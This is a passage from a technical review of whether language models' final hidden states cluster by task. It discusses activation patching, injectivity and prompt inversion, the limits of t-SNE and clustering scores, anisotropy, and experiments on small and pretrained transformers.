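### Why patching the final state transfers an answer

No layers follow the final hidden state, so a vector inserted there cannot be combined with the query. Suppose a researcher saves the final state z of "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →" and writes it over the final state of "Spain →". The prediction is now softmax(W_U z), so the model answers "Rome". It would give the same answer to any other query, because the patch transfers the answer for Italy rather than the task of naming capitals.

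Adding a vector v leaves the query's own state in place. If the researcher adds v after the normalisation, the logits become

W_U(z + v) = W_U z + W_U v

The last term is the same for every query, so v always multiplies the odds of token i against token j by exp((w_i − w_j) · v). If v is added before the normalisation, the size of the shift varies somewhat with h, but its pattern across the vocabulary stays the same.

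Such a shift could raise the odds of all capital cities against all other words. It could not favour "Madrid" for Spain and "Rome" for Italy, so it would help only where the query's state already ranked the right capital above the others. Antonyms again rule out a constant shift. In the two-dimensional model, the two antonym states average to (0, 0), so adding their average changes nothing. Any vector that favours "cold" over "hot" does so even when the query is "cold" and the correct answer is "hot".

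This explains why Todd and colleagues' function vectors lost nearly all their effect in late layers on most tasks, and why Kwon and colleagues had to compute a separate correction for each query.

A constant shift can still have a large effect when the model writes a long answer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector that improves a model's answers to mathematics problems when added at a chosen layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one. It worked mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The new first word influences the rest of the answer, which isn't possible when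 the answer is a single token.

The vector for the second-to-last layer improved accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. When Sinii and colleagues added it after the last layer instead of before, it helped only about as much as the last-layer vector, so the extra improvement depended on the last layer's computation.

### Different prompts have different states

A recent theorem seems to contradict the claim that prompts with different tasks can share a final state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that decoders are almost surely injective, meaning that no two prompts lead to the same final hidden state. The state would then identify the prompt and therefore the task.

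The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case, and such a setting always exists. For instance, an attention head could copy the first token at which the prompts differ to the final position. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final state. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that this remains true after any finite number of training steps.

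They also looked for collisions in existing models and found none among the roughly five billion pairs formed by 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.620 apart at the final layer and 0.001 apart after the first. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

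This result may be surprising, because individual operations such as normalisation map different inputs to the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes between all the vectors that someone could feed into a transformer, on which it is not invertible, and the inputs it actually receives, on which it can be. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so a continuous space has room for a different vector for each one.

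Injectivity is compatible with the readout argument. In a real model, the two prompts with the answer "cold" might end at (1.5, 0) and (1.4999, 0.0002) rather than at the same point. These states are different, as the theorem requires, but the distance between them is tiny compared with that between states 2 or 3 apart. If the normalisation also keeps them apart, their next-token distributions also differ slightly. Injectivity guarantees only that the distance between two states is not zero, so it does not imply that prompts for the same task lie close together or that a linear probe can identify the task.

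Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still in the state. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but it makes the presence of information a very weak finding. The theorem also applies to a model with random weights, which cannot perform any of these tasks. That a final state determines the task is therefore no evidence that the model has identified the task.

Rounding can also erase small differences between final states. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) proves that some pairs of different sequences have final states that become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. One example is a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. The states need never coincide exactly, so this doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem. But many models compute in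 bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so the difference can disappear.

Barbero and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long run of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the run reached about 300 digits. This is what the theory would predict, but the test measured only Gemini's answers, not its hidden states. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) examined hidden states directly in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no two prompts with identical states, even after rounding activations to 8 bits. For the pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart, however, the separation between states shrank with longer contexts and coarser rounding.

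### Recovering a prompt from its prediction

A hidden state can identify a prompt uniquely even if there is no practical way to recover the prompt from it. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts with SIPIT, an algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the resulting hidden state matches the observed one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. But both SIPIT and the method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) need the hidden states at every position. Nobody in this line of work has yet given an efficient, exact method for recovering the prompt from the final hidden state alone.

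Recovering prompts from next-token probabilities tests the final state more directly, since the probabilities contain nearly the same information. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia text with a synonym and measured how the model's later predictions changed. Far from the replaced word, the KL divergence, a measure of difference that gives most weight to likely tokens, fell towards zero. But the exact 16-bit probabilities still differed, so traces of the earlier word remained, mostly in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

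Morris and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from a single next-token distribution, using a collection of 2.33 million instructions. Given distributions from Llama 2 7B, the model exactly recovered 27% of unseen prompts from the same collection. It reconstructed prompts poorly unless it had almost the entire distribution.

Nazir and colleagues repeated the experiment with a compressed input of about d numbers in place of the full distribution. Exact recovery was 27.0%, close to the earlier method's 26.6%, as the readout argument predicts. It dropped to 9.1% on coding requests and 4.1% on a set of conversations. On the original collection, exact recovery rose to 51% when they used the distributions from 32 successive output tokens instead of one. Some details of the prompt were evidently much easier to recover from later states than from the first.

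One incorrect reconstruction kept the form of the original question but changed the names. The prompt asked whether John Steinbeck must have won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* appeared, and the reconstruction asked whether *The Catcher in the Rye* must have won the Pulitzer Prize in the year it appeared. The type of request might therefore be easier to recover from the final state than its details. However, this is one of only a few published examples, and a model trained on millions of instructions can guess common forms of question with little help from the probabilities.

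### Information about later tokens

Many answers are longer than one token, and the first token may reveal little about the task. "The" could begin a translation, a summary or an explanation. So it matters whether the final state also contains information about tokens beyond the next one.

The best evidence comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a small draft model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check the guesses in a single pass. *LK Losses* (2026) describes one version, Medusa, in which several small networks read the same final hidden state and each predicts the token at a different later position. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which Medusa produced 2.59 tokens per pass with the chat model Vicuna 13B, while ordinary decoding produces one.

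Final states are therefore useful for predicting more than the next token, but the figure probably overstates how much they contain about the future. Medusa proposes several candidates for each position, and only one has to be right. Some later tokens can also be guessed from the next one. A state that strongly predicts "New" makes "York" a good guess for the token after it, even if the model has not computed a prediction that far ahead.

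*EAGLE* (2024) instead trained a draft model to predict the large model's next last-layer state from the earlier ones. The draft model also receives the token the large model has just generated, so it doesn't have to predict that token. In the same comparison, this method produced 3.98 tokens per pass. But the draft model uses last-layer states from many positions, so the improvement doesn't come from the final hidden state alone.

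The last-layer state contains the same information as the full next-token distribution. The tail of that distribution may reflect later tokens, and Medusa's results suggest that the state contains some information about them. Li, Wei and colleagues therefore go too far when they use the readout argument to claim that last-layer states are "inherently limited to the next token".

Their experiments support a more modest claim, that the lower layers contributed information about later tokens that the draft model could not get from the last layer. With Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the last-layer states in the draft model's input with a mixture of states from low, middle and high layers. The number of tokens per pass rose from 5.37 to 6.13 on general chat questions and from 5.22 to 6.23 on school mathematics problems. The last-layer states may still have contained this information in a form too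 complicated for the draft model to use, since it has only one transformer layer.

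## How is clustering measured, and what can a t-SNE plot show?

To test whether final hidden states cluster by task, researchers must compare hundreds of vectors, each with thousands of coordinates. Most papers use a two-dimensional plot, a numerical score, or both. The most common plotting method, t-SNE, is good at showing which vectors are neighbours but unreliable for judging how far apart the groups are.

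### How t-SNE makes a plot

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) first turns the distances between the original vectors into probabilities. For a vector x_i, the probability of picking x_j as its neighbour is

P(j|i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²), summed over every k except i

The width σ_i determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user sets one perplexity for all vectors, and the algorithm adjusts each σ_i until the entropy of vector i's probabilities equals log₂ of the perplexity. A vector that spread its probability evenly over 30 neighbours would have a perplexity of 30, so the setting is roughly the number of neighbours each vector has. Typical values are between 5 and 50.

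For n vectors, the algorithm combines the two directions into P_ij = (P(j|i) + P(i|j)) / 2n. It then gives every vector a point y_i on the plane and computes a similarity for each pair of points:

Q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l

Finally, it moves the points step by step to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij)

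The loss is highest when two neighbours are far apart on the plot (P_ij is large and Q_ij is small). The algorithm stops at a local minimum, so different starting positions can produce different plots.

### Why sizes and gaps are unreliable

Because σ_i adapts to each vector, t-SNE evens out differences in density. If a cluster becomes ten times wider, the widths σ_i grow with it and the probabilities inside the cluster hardly change. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) used t-SNE to plot two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two came out about the same size.

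The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because the objective hardly distinguishes a cluster that is far away from one that is twice as far. The exponential in P is about 10⁻²² at a distance of 10σ and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at 20σ, and both are practically zero. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the distances well, but lower values made the clusters look equidistant. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the distances well.

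At low perplexities, t-SNE can also show clusters in random noise. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 points drawn from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the plot at perplexity 2 showed distinct clumps.

### The same plot from weak and strong clusters

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. However, clusters that look well separated in a t-SNE plot may not be well separated in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce exactly the same plot as data with strong ones.

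Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in P(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities and the plot stay the same.

Suppose prompts for the same task are 1 apart and prompts for different tasks are 10 apart. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to 100.0 and 100.5. The tasks are now barely separated, but t-SNE still draws the same well-separated clusters. We could construct such data by giving each prompt its own extra coordinate, set to 70.7 for that prompt and 0 for all others.

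Hidden states may have a similar structure. Each prompt's wording, query and answer shift its state in various directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. If these shifts are roughly independent and similar in size, they add nearly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE then filters out that amount, which is useful for finding a weak task signal. But tight clusters on the plot do not show that the task accounts for much of the distance between states.

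t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, the mean was closer to most points than they were to each other, so it became their nearest neighbour and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. A researcher who plots the average of all prompts alongside the prompts themselves could cause this by accident.

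A t-SNE plot can make ambiguous inputs look unambiguous. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, applied t-SNE to vectors that a neural network had computed from images. Images that the network could not classify confidently still landed in well-separated clusters. A prompt whose examples fit two tasks might likewise appear inside a single cluster.

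### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and projects every vector onto the first two. Because the projection is linear, it cannot split a continuous cloud of points into separate groups, as t-SNE can. But the first two directions may capture little of the variation. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plotted 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs using vectors from a language model. The first two components accounted for less than 7% of the variance, and the PCA plot was a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics.

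Even principal components that account for nearly all the variance can miss a grouping. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined hidden states for text in ten languages. In the middle layers of Qwen3 and several other models, two components accounted for 98% of the variance, but a linear probe on them identified the language no better than chance. A probe on the remaining directions was 96–99% accurate. A PCA plot of these layers would therefore wrongly suggest that the states contain no information about language.

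UMAP, like t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbouring points close together in the plot. We can think of both methods as pulling neighbours together and pushing all points apart. UMAP pulls harder, so its clusters are tighter, but this tightness comes partly from the method and is not evidence of stronger grouping in the data. When Bergam and colleagues weakened the clusters in a biological data set, some clusters moved in the UMAP plot, but it otherwise looked much the same.

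In tests on four data sets, de Bodt and colleagues found that t-SNE preserved the most nearest neighbours, while PCA and another distance-preserving method best preserved the overall distances. They recommend using two-dimensional plots to suggest hypotheses, then testing them on the original vectors.

### Scores on the original vectors

The simplest test compares the average distance between prompts for the same task with the average distance between prompts for different tasks. Hendel and colleagues published histograms of these distances alongside their t-SNE plot. However, two similar tasks can overlap completely without changing the averages much, because most of the between-task average comes from distances to other tasks.

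The silhouette score compares each vector with only the closest other task:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the vector's average distance to the other vectors of its own task, and b is its average distance to the vectors of whichever other task is closest on average. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and researchers usually report the mean over all vectors.

Suppose a capital-city prompt is at distances of 2 and 4 from two other capital prompts, 5 and 7 from two antonym prompts, and 4 from each of two translation prompts. Then a = 3, b = 4 and s = 0.25. If the farther capital prompt moves to a distance of 10, a rises to 6 and s falls to −0.33, even though the nearest neighbour is still a capital prompt. A task whose states form two distant groups, perhaps one for each prompt format, therefore gets a lower silhouette score.

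The silhouette score can also be low for a task that a linear probe identifies perfectly. In the earlier example with "chilly", the antonym of "hot" has a = 3 and b = 1, so s = −0.67.

Nearest-neighbour purity is the share of a vector's k nearest neighbours that come from the same task. With ten equally common tasks, random vectors would score about 10%. Purity depends only on the order of the distances, so adding a constant to every squared distance does not change it. In the example where distances of 1 and 10 became 100.0 and 100.5, purity stays at 100% while the silhouette score falls from 0.9 to 0.005. Purity is therefore a better match than the silhouette score for what t-SNE shows, but it does not measure how well separated the tasks are. Near-duplicate prompts can inflate purity, since a prompt's closest neighbour may be almost the same text.

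Another approach is to cluster the vectors without using the labels, then compare the clusters with the tasks. The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) then counts the pairs of prompts that share both a task and a cluster, and corrects for chance:

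ARI = (pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random assignments. Suppose there are six prompts, three for each of two tasks, and k-means puts one of them in the wrong cluster. Four pairs share both a task and a cluster, compared with 2.8 expected by chance and a maximum of 6.5, so the ARI is 1.2 / 3.7 = 0.32. Five of the six prompts are in the right cluster, so the accuracy of the same result is 83%. Papers that report different scores can therefore make similar results look very different.

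k-means works best when clusters are round and similar in size. It may split a long cluster in two or merge two small ones, and its result depends on k and the starting centres. A low ARI also doesn't mean that the states have no clusters, because they may group clearly by something other than the task, such as the answer.

All of these scores should come from the original vectors. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* clustered with k-means and evaluated the results with the ARI and two other scores, but it applied t-SNE before k-means whenever this improved the clustering. Its scores may therefore partly reflect the separation that t-SNE adds.

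### Anisotropy and very large coordinates

Many studies measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Cosines are hard to interpret when hidden states are anisotropic, meaning they tend to point in similar directions. Holmström and colleagues measured the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states in 21 models. In the middle layers, the average rose above 0.85 in every model and reached 0.99 in Qwen3. In such a layer, a cosine of 0.9 between two prompts for the same task would be little evidence of clustering, since unrelated text might score just as high.

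A few very large coordinates can make the cosine similarity between two otherwise unrelated states high. Suppose two states have 4,096 coordinates, one of which is 100 in both, while the others are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The large coordinate contributes 10,000 to the dot product, and the others contribute 0 on average. The squared length of each state is about 10,000 + 4,095, so the cosine is about 0.71, even though the states share only one coordinate.

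Centring subtracts the mean of all the states from each state. This removes the shared 100 and brings the cosine close to zero. Because centring moves every vector by the same amount, it doesn't change Euclidean distances, or a t-SNE plot or silhouette score based on them.

Centring is not enough if the large coordinate varies from prompt to prompt. One remedy is to standardise the states by dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that none dominates. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that earlier work found standardising made cosine similarity informative again. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so that the data vary equally in every direction.

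Whitening can also destroy the clusters it is meant to reveal. It amplifies directions with little variance, which may be mostly noise or have almost no effect on the next token. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the states normally vary in only 999 directions. Full whitening then makes every pair of prompts equally far apart, regardless of task. Researchers can avoid this by using more prompts than dimensions or by keeping only the leading principal components, though the language result above shows that those components may not contain the information of interest.

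### Is the last layer more affected?

Anisotropy may be weaker in the last layer than in the middle layers. In four of the five model families that Holmström and colleagues studied, the average cosine similarity dropped sharply over the final two layers. But *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that similarities between words in Llama models were stable in the middle layers and rose again towards the last layer.

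The choice of tokens also affects measured similarity. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last token's hidden states across different prompts and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in Pythia. The values varied little between layers, but it did not measure the final layer.

Some of the distortion in middle layers comes from the first token of the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that this token's vector can become thousands of times longer than usual in those layers. The states of a whole prompt then vary almost entirely along one direction. The lengths even out again in the late layers. A study that compares only final positions avoids this problem because it leaves out the first token's vector.

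The last layer has large coordinates of its own. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) counted the last-layer coordinates that had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text fragments, and found between 4 and 38 in each of eight models. Such coordinates tended to be more common in the last layer than in earlier layers, and most of the last layer's were not extreme earlier.

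In most of the models, these coordinates raised the scores of common words such as "the", so two final hidden states might look similar only because both prompts make a common word likely. But the coordinates are also part of the prediction. Setting all 36 to zero in Pythia-12B reduced its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing them to get a clearer picture of tasks therefore changes what the study measures. It is better to report results both with and without them.

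### Checks for a clustering claim

To test whether a clustering score could be due to chance, researchers can shuffle the task labels many times while leaving the vectors unchanged. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Cosines can also be compared with a baseline. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), which studied how successive layers change Llama's hidden states, first measured cosines between changes at different tokens. These had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.033, so a cosine of −0.1 was unusual.

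Shuffling can also control for a known confound. Holmström and colleagues found that one measure of how similarly models represent different languages correlated at 0.84 with performance across languages. When they shuffled the performance scores only within model families, the association was no longer significant (p = 0.40), so it came mainly from differences between families. For task clusters, the equivalent is shuffling labels only among prompts with the same format. A small p-value still doesn't show that the clusters are strong, because with enough prompts even a tiny difference is significant.

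The input embeddings provide another baseline. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* measured how well the vectors clustered at layer 0, before any transformer layer had processed them. In a small model trained from scratch, this score barely changed during training, while the scores of higher layers rose. But if every prompt ends in the same arrow, the layer 0 vectors at the final position contain nothing about the task, and any later layer will look better. A stricter baseline averages the input embeddings of all the tokens in each prompt. If these averages cluster by task as well as the final hidden states do, shared vocabulary is enough to explain the clustering.

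A study should report the score for every layer, because the best of 32 scores will look good partly by luck. For existing language models, *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* reports only the layer with the best score, so these results do not show how well the final layer clusters. Researchers should also repeat k-means and t-SNE with several random seeds and on new samples of prompts, since a result that is stable across seeds may not hold on another sample.

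Researchers should use one set of prompts to choose the layer, number of clusters and preprocessing, and to compute the mean for centring and the matrix for whitening. They should report the score on a second set, which needs new wording as well as new queries. Otherwise, prompts about the capitals of Spain and France may have similar hidden states only because the rest of their text is identical.

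## Do the final hidden states of language models cluster by task?

In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, hidden states at the final position group by task, usually more strongly in higher layers. Evidence for large pretrained models is more limited and comes mostly from middle layers. Researchers have measured last-layer states in chat models answering yes-or-no questions and in reasoning models reading grid puzzles. The task, or the type of task, can still be identified from these states, but they also group by the answer the model is about to give or by the appearance of the puzzle.

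### A small model trained on instructions

*Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* tests whether a small model clusters its hidden states by task. The researchers controlled the model's training data completely. A transformer could also identify tasks without clustering, if later layers used some complicated rule to pick out a task from scattered hidden states.

They made up 50 tasks, each consisting of five pairs of an input symbol and an output symbol. Many tasks share inputs, but no two share a pair. An instruction is a string of other symbols that follows a random pattern, and each task has between one and six patterns. A prompt is an instruction followed by an input symbol, and the model has to predict the output symbol. The final position therefore holds the input symbol, and only the instruction identifies the task.

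The main model has six layers and 23 million parameters. Throughout training, the researchers collected the hidden states at the final position in every layer and clustered them using k-means, with k set to the true number of tasks. They compared the clusters with the tasks using the adjusted Rand index and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. They reduced the states to three dimensions with t-SNE before clustering when doing so improved the result.

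Clustering by task improved during training and then levelled off at a high value. Higher layers tended to cluster better than lower ones. The clusters remained, and improved, long after the model had reached its best accuracy on unseen instructions. Models with 32 and 2,048 dimensions instead of 768 showed the same trends.

Accuracy stayed near zero for the first few epochs while the training loss fell, and then accuracy rose abruptly. The researchers suggest that the model learns to tell the tasks apart before it learns to carry them out. In the higher layers, clustering and accuracy correlated at more than 0.6 during training. This is weak evidence of a connection, since any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

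One of their measurements avoids the problems with t-SNE and k-means. For each prompt with an unseen instruction, they found the ten nearest training prompts in the original space and measured the share that had the same task, which rose sharply during training. They also predicted each prompt's output from its neighbours, and accuracy increased in higher layers. Neighbouring states therefore tended to share an answer as well as a task.

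To check whether the model simply grouped similar instructions, the researchers replaced one symbol in an existing instruction and assigned the result to a new task, with the same inputs but different outputs. This is like changing "return the initial letter" to "return the secondary letter". According to an earlier version of *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, F1 still exceeded 0.9 late in training on a set that contained both the original and the altered instructions, which grouping by wording alone would have put together.

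The hard examples came from the training data, so the model could have memorised the exceptions. They also require different outputs for the same input, so a model that grouped states by answer rather than by task would separate them too.

Another experiment in the same work used the last layer to try to change the outputs for three unwanted tasks while disturbing the others as little as possible. The researchers trained a classifier on the final hidden state to recognise the three tasks, and a new output layer produced the output whenever the classifier detected one of them. The training data included only one example of each other task. With a linear classifier, the model gave the new outputs every time, and its accuracy on the other tasks fell by 8.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole model also produced the new outputs every time, but accuracy on the other tasks fell by 21.0 points.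 A linear classifier could therefore largely, though not perfectly, separate these three tasks from the others using the final hidden state.

Small models can keep task information in the last layer with less effect on their predictions than large ones. The vocabulary here has about 60 symbols, so the unembedding has about 60 rows, while the hidden state has 768 dimensions. This leaves about 700 directions that can hold task information without affecting the prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has far more tokens than dimensions, almost every direction affects the prediction at least slightly. The 32-dimensional model is closer to Llama in this respect because it has more symbols than dimensions, and it also formed clusters.

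### Three categories or sixteen tasks

The researchers then tested existing models in natural language, using 16 of Hendel and colleagues' tasks: six translation tasks, six linguistic ones such as antonyms and plurals, and four factual ones such as capitals. ChatGPT reworded each task's description 50 times, and the researchers combined the rewordings with ten query words per task. The query word was again in the final position.

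For LLaMA-7B, the clusters matched the labels with an F1 of 0.959 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.872. The researchers labeled prompts by category (translation, linguistic or factual) rather than by which of the 16 tasks they came from, so a perfect score would mean only that the three categories formed separate clusters.

They also scored the clusters against finer labels. One label was the description an instruction came from, which identifies the individual task because each task had one description. Another combined the description with the query-answer pair, so prompts with the same label differed only in the wording of the instruction. The table gives the adjusted Rand index for each label.

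| Model | Three categories | 16 individual tasks | Same task, query and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.872 | 0.438 | 0.903 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.855 | 0.381 | 0.893 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Instruct | 0.756 | 0.339 | 0.890 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.697 | 0.485 | 0.345 |
| Instruct-GPT-J-6B | 0.749 | 0.290 | 0.084 |

In every model, the final hidden states clustered much less strongly by individual task than by category. In the three LLaMA models, they clustered most strongly by shared query and answer. The individual task is a level of grouping between these two, and it matched the LLaMA states least well.

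Vocabulary could explain much of this pattern. The last token is the query word, so prompts with the same query start with the same vector at the final position. The factual tasks also use names of places and people as queries, while the other tasks use ordinary words. The input-embedding baseline would test this, but the researchers reported it only for their small model.

The scores are also weak evidence about the last layer, because they come from whichever layer had the best F1 for the three categories. Another layer might separate the 16 tasks better.

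Hidden states may naturally group by task category. In a variant of the small-model experiment where similar tasks shared three input-output pairs, the states of similar tasks formed large clusters, with smaller clusters for the individual tasks inside them. How well hidden states "cluster by task" therefore depends partly on whether a study labels categories or individual tasks.

### The state as a sum of task and token

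*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* describes the groups in more detail, also using small transformers trained from scratch, but on sequences from hidden sources. In one experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model has to work out which die is being rolled to predict the next roll. In another, each sequence comes from one of three Markov chains, tables that give the probability of each of six symbols following the current one. A third uses linear regression, where the task is a set of weights and the model predicts y from x.

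The researchers' central claim is that, after a long enough sequence, the hidden state is approximately a sum:

h ≈ μ + θ_task + ν_token

Here μ is the average state at that position in the sequence. The task vector θ_task is the average state for one task minus the average over all tasks, and ν_token is the corresponding difference for the current token. They break the claim into four properties, from the weakest to the strongest:

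- P0: in long sequences, the task and the current token together determine the hidden state.
- P1: the two contributions simply add, so a given task shifts the state by the same amount whatever the current token is.
- P2: in shorter sequences, a weighted average of the task vectors replaces the single task vector.
- P3: the weights in that average match the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks, given the sequence so far.

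Suppose the rolls so far make the first die 70% likely, the second 20% and the third 10%. Under P3, the task part of the state is 0.7θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ + 0.1θ₃, which lies between the three task vectors but closest to the first. As more rolls make one die nearly certain, the task part approaches that die's vector. Prompts with few or ambiguous examples should therefore fall between clusters, and studies with longer prompts should find tighter clusters.

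The properties held well in the middle layers. At layer 3 (counting from 0) of the six-layer Markov model, the weights and the Bayesian probabilities were highest for the same task in almost every case. The task and the current token explained all but 1.2% of the variance in the hidden states.

Adding task and token vectors does not guarantee clusters by task. If two task vectors are 2 apart and two token vectors are 6 apart, a state's nearest neighbour will have the same token and a different task. At layer 3 of the Markov model, tokens and tasks contributed similar amounts of variance, but k-means on the leading principal components still separated the three tasks into three pure clusters without labels.

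When the model had also learned 64 rarer tasks, task vectors found in this way identified the right main task only 51% of the time. This rose to 99% when the researchers removed the effect of the current token before looking for clusters. A study of real prompts could similarly miss task clusters if it doesn't account for differences between query words.

### Why the sum breaks down near the output

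In the last layers of the Markov and regression models, the contributions of task and token no longer added up in this way. The researchers measured this by splitting the variance that task and token explain into a part for the task alone, a part for the token alone, and a part for their interaction. If P1 holds, the interaction part is close to zero.

| Layer | Interaction, dice | Interaction, Markov chains |
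|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 51.2% |

In the 16-layer regression model, the interaction rose from under 0.1% at layer 4 to 11.7% at layer 14. Task and token still determined the state almost completely, leaving only 0.5% of the variance unexplained at the last layer of the Markov model. So P0 held at the last layer of the Markov model, while P1 failed.

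A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose task A maps x to "up" and y to "down", and task B does the reverse. In a middle layer, the state could have one coordinate for the task and another for the token:

| Prompt | Middle-layer state | Prediction | Last-layer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, token x | (1, 1) | up | (1, 0) |
| Task A, token y | (1, −1) | down | (−1, 0) |
| Task B, token x | (−1, 1) | down | (−1, 0) |
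| Task B, token y | (−1, −1) | up | (1, 0) |

The first coordinate of the middle-layer state separates the tasks perfectly. If the last layer contains only the prediction, each task has one state at (1, 0) and one at (−1, 0). Both tasks have the same average state, so their task vectors are zero and no linear probe can distinguish them. The task information is now part of the prediction, and recovering it also requires the current token.

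This also explains the difference between the experiments. The next roll of a die does not depend on the current one, so preparing a prediction creates no interaction. In a Markov chain, the current symbol determines which row of the transition table applies, and in the regression, the prediction is the product of the task's weights and the current input. Most language tasks are more like these two than the dice, because the right answer depends on both the task and the query.

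The researchers tested this explanation on the Markov model. They predicted the hidden state at each layer from the task label, the current token and the model's output logits. Together, these three predictors explained 92% to 97% of the variance at every layer. The researchers then calculated how much each predictor could explain of the variance left over by the other two.

This share was about 4% to 5% for the logits in the first two layers and 86% in the last. The task label's share was at most 5% in the first two layers, peaked at 70% to 71% in layers 2 and 3, and fell to 42% in the last layer. Adding the logits accounted for essentially all of the interaction in the late layers. The researchers conclude that the task information merges into the next-token prediction as the state approaches the output.

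The 42% is a share of a small remainder of the variance. Given how much the three predictors explain together, the label's separate contribution is about 2% to 6% of all the variance in the last layer, compared with 7% to 20% in layers 2 and 3. The figure for the logits is high partly because the model computes them from the last-layer state.

The last layer still represented the task. When the researchers projected the last-layer states onto that layer's task vectors, the resulting weights followed the Bayesian probabilities even more closely than in the middle layers. Real tasks are rarely exact opposites like A and B, so their average predictions differ and their task vectors do not cancel out. These models also have 128 dimensions but only six symbols, which leaves more than 120 directions that the unembedding does not use.

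Another experiment shows that final states can be clearly structured by something other than the task and the recent tokens. The researchers scattered the characters of a balanced string of brackets among random symbols, with the complete string acting as the task. At some positions, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance in the last-layer states. The whole sequence of brackets so far explained about 97% of the variance, whereas a running count of open brackets explained 16% to 42%.

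### Twelve pretrained models

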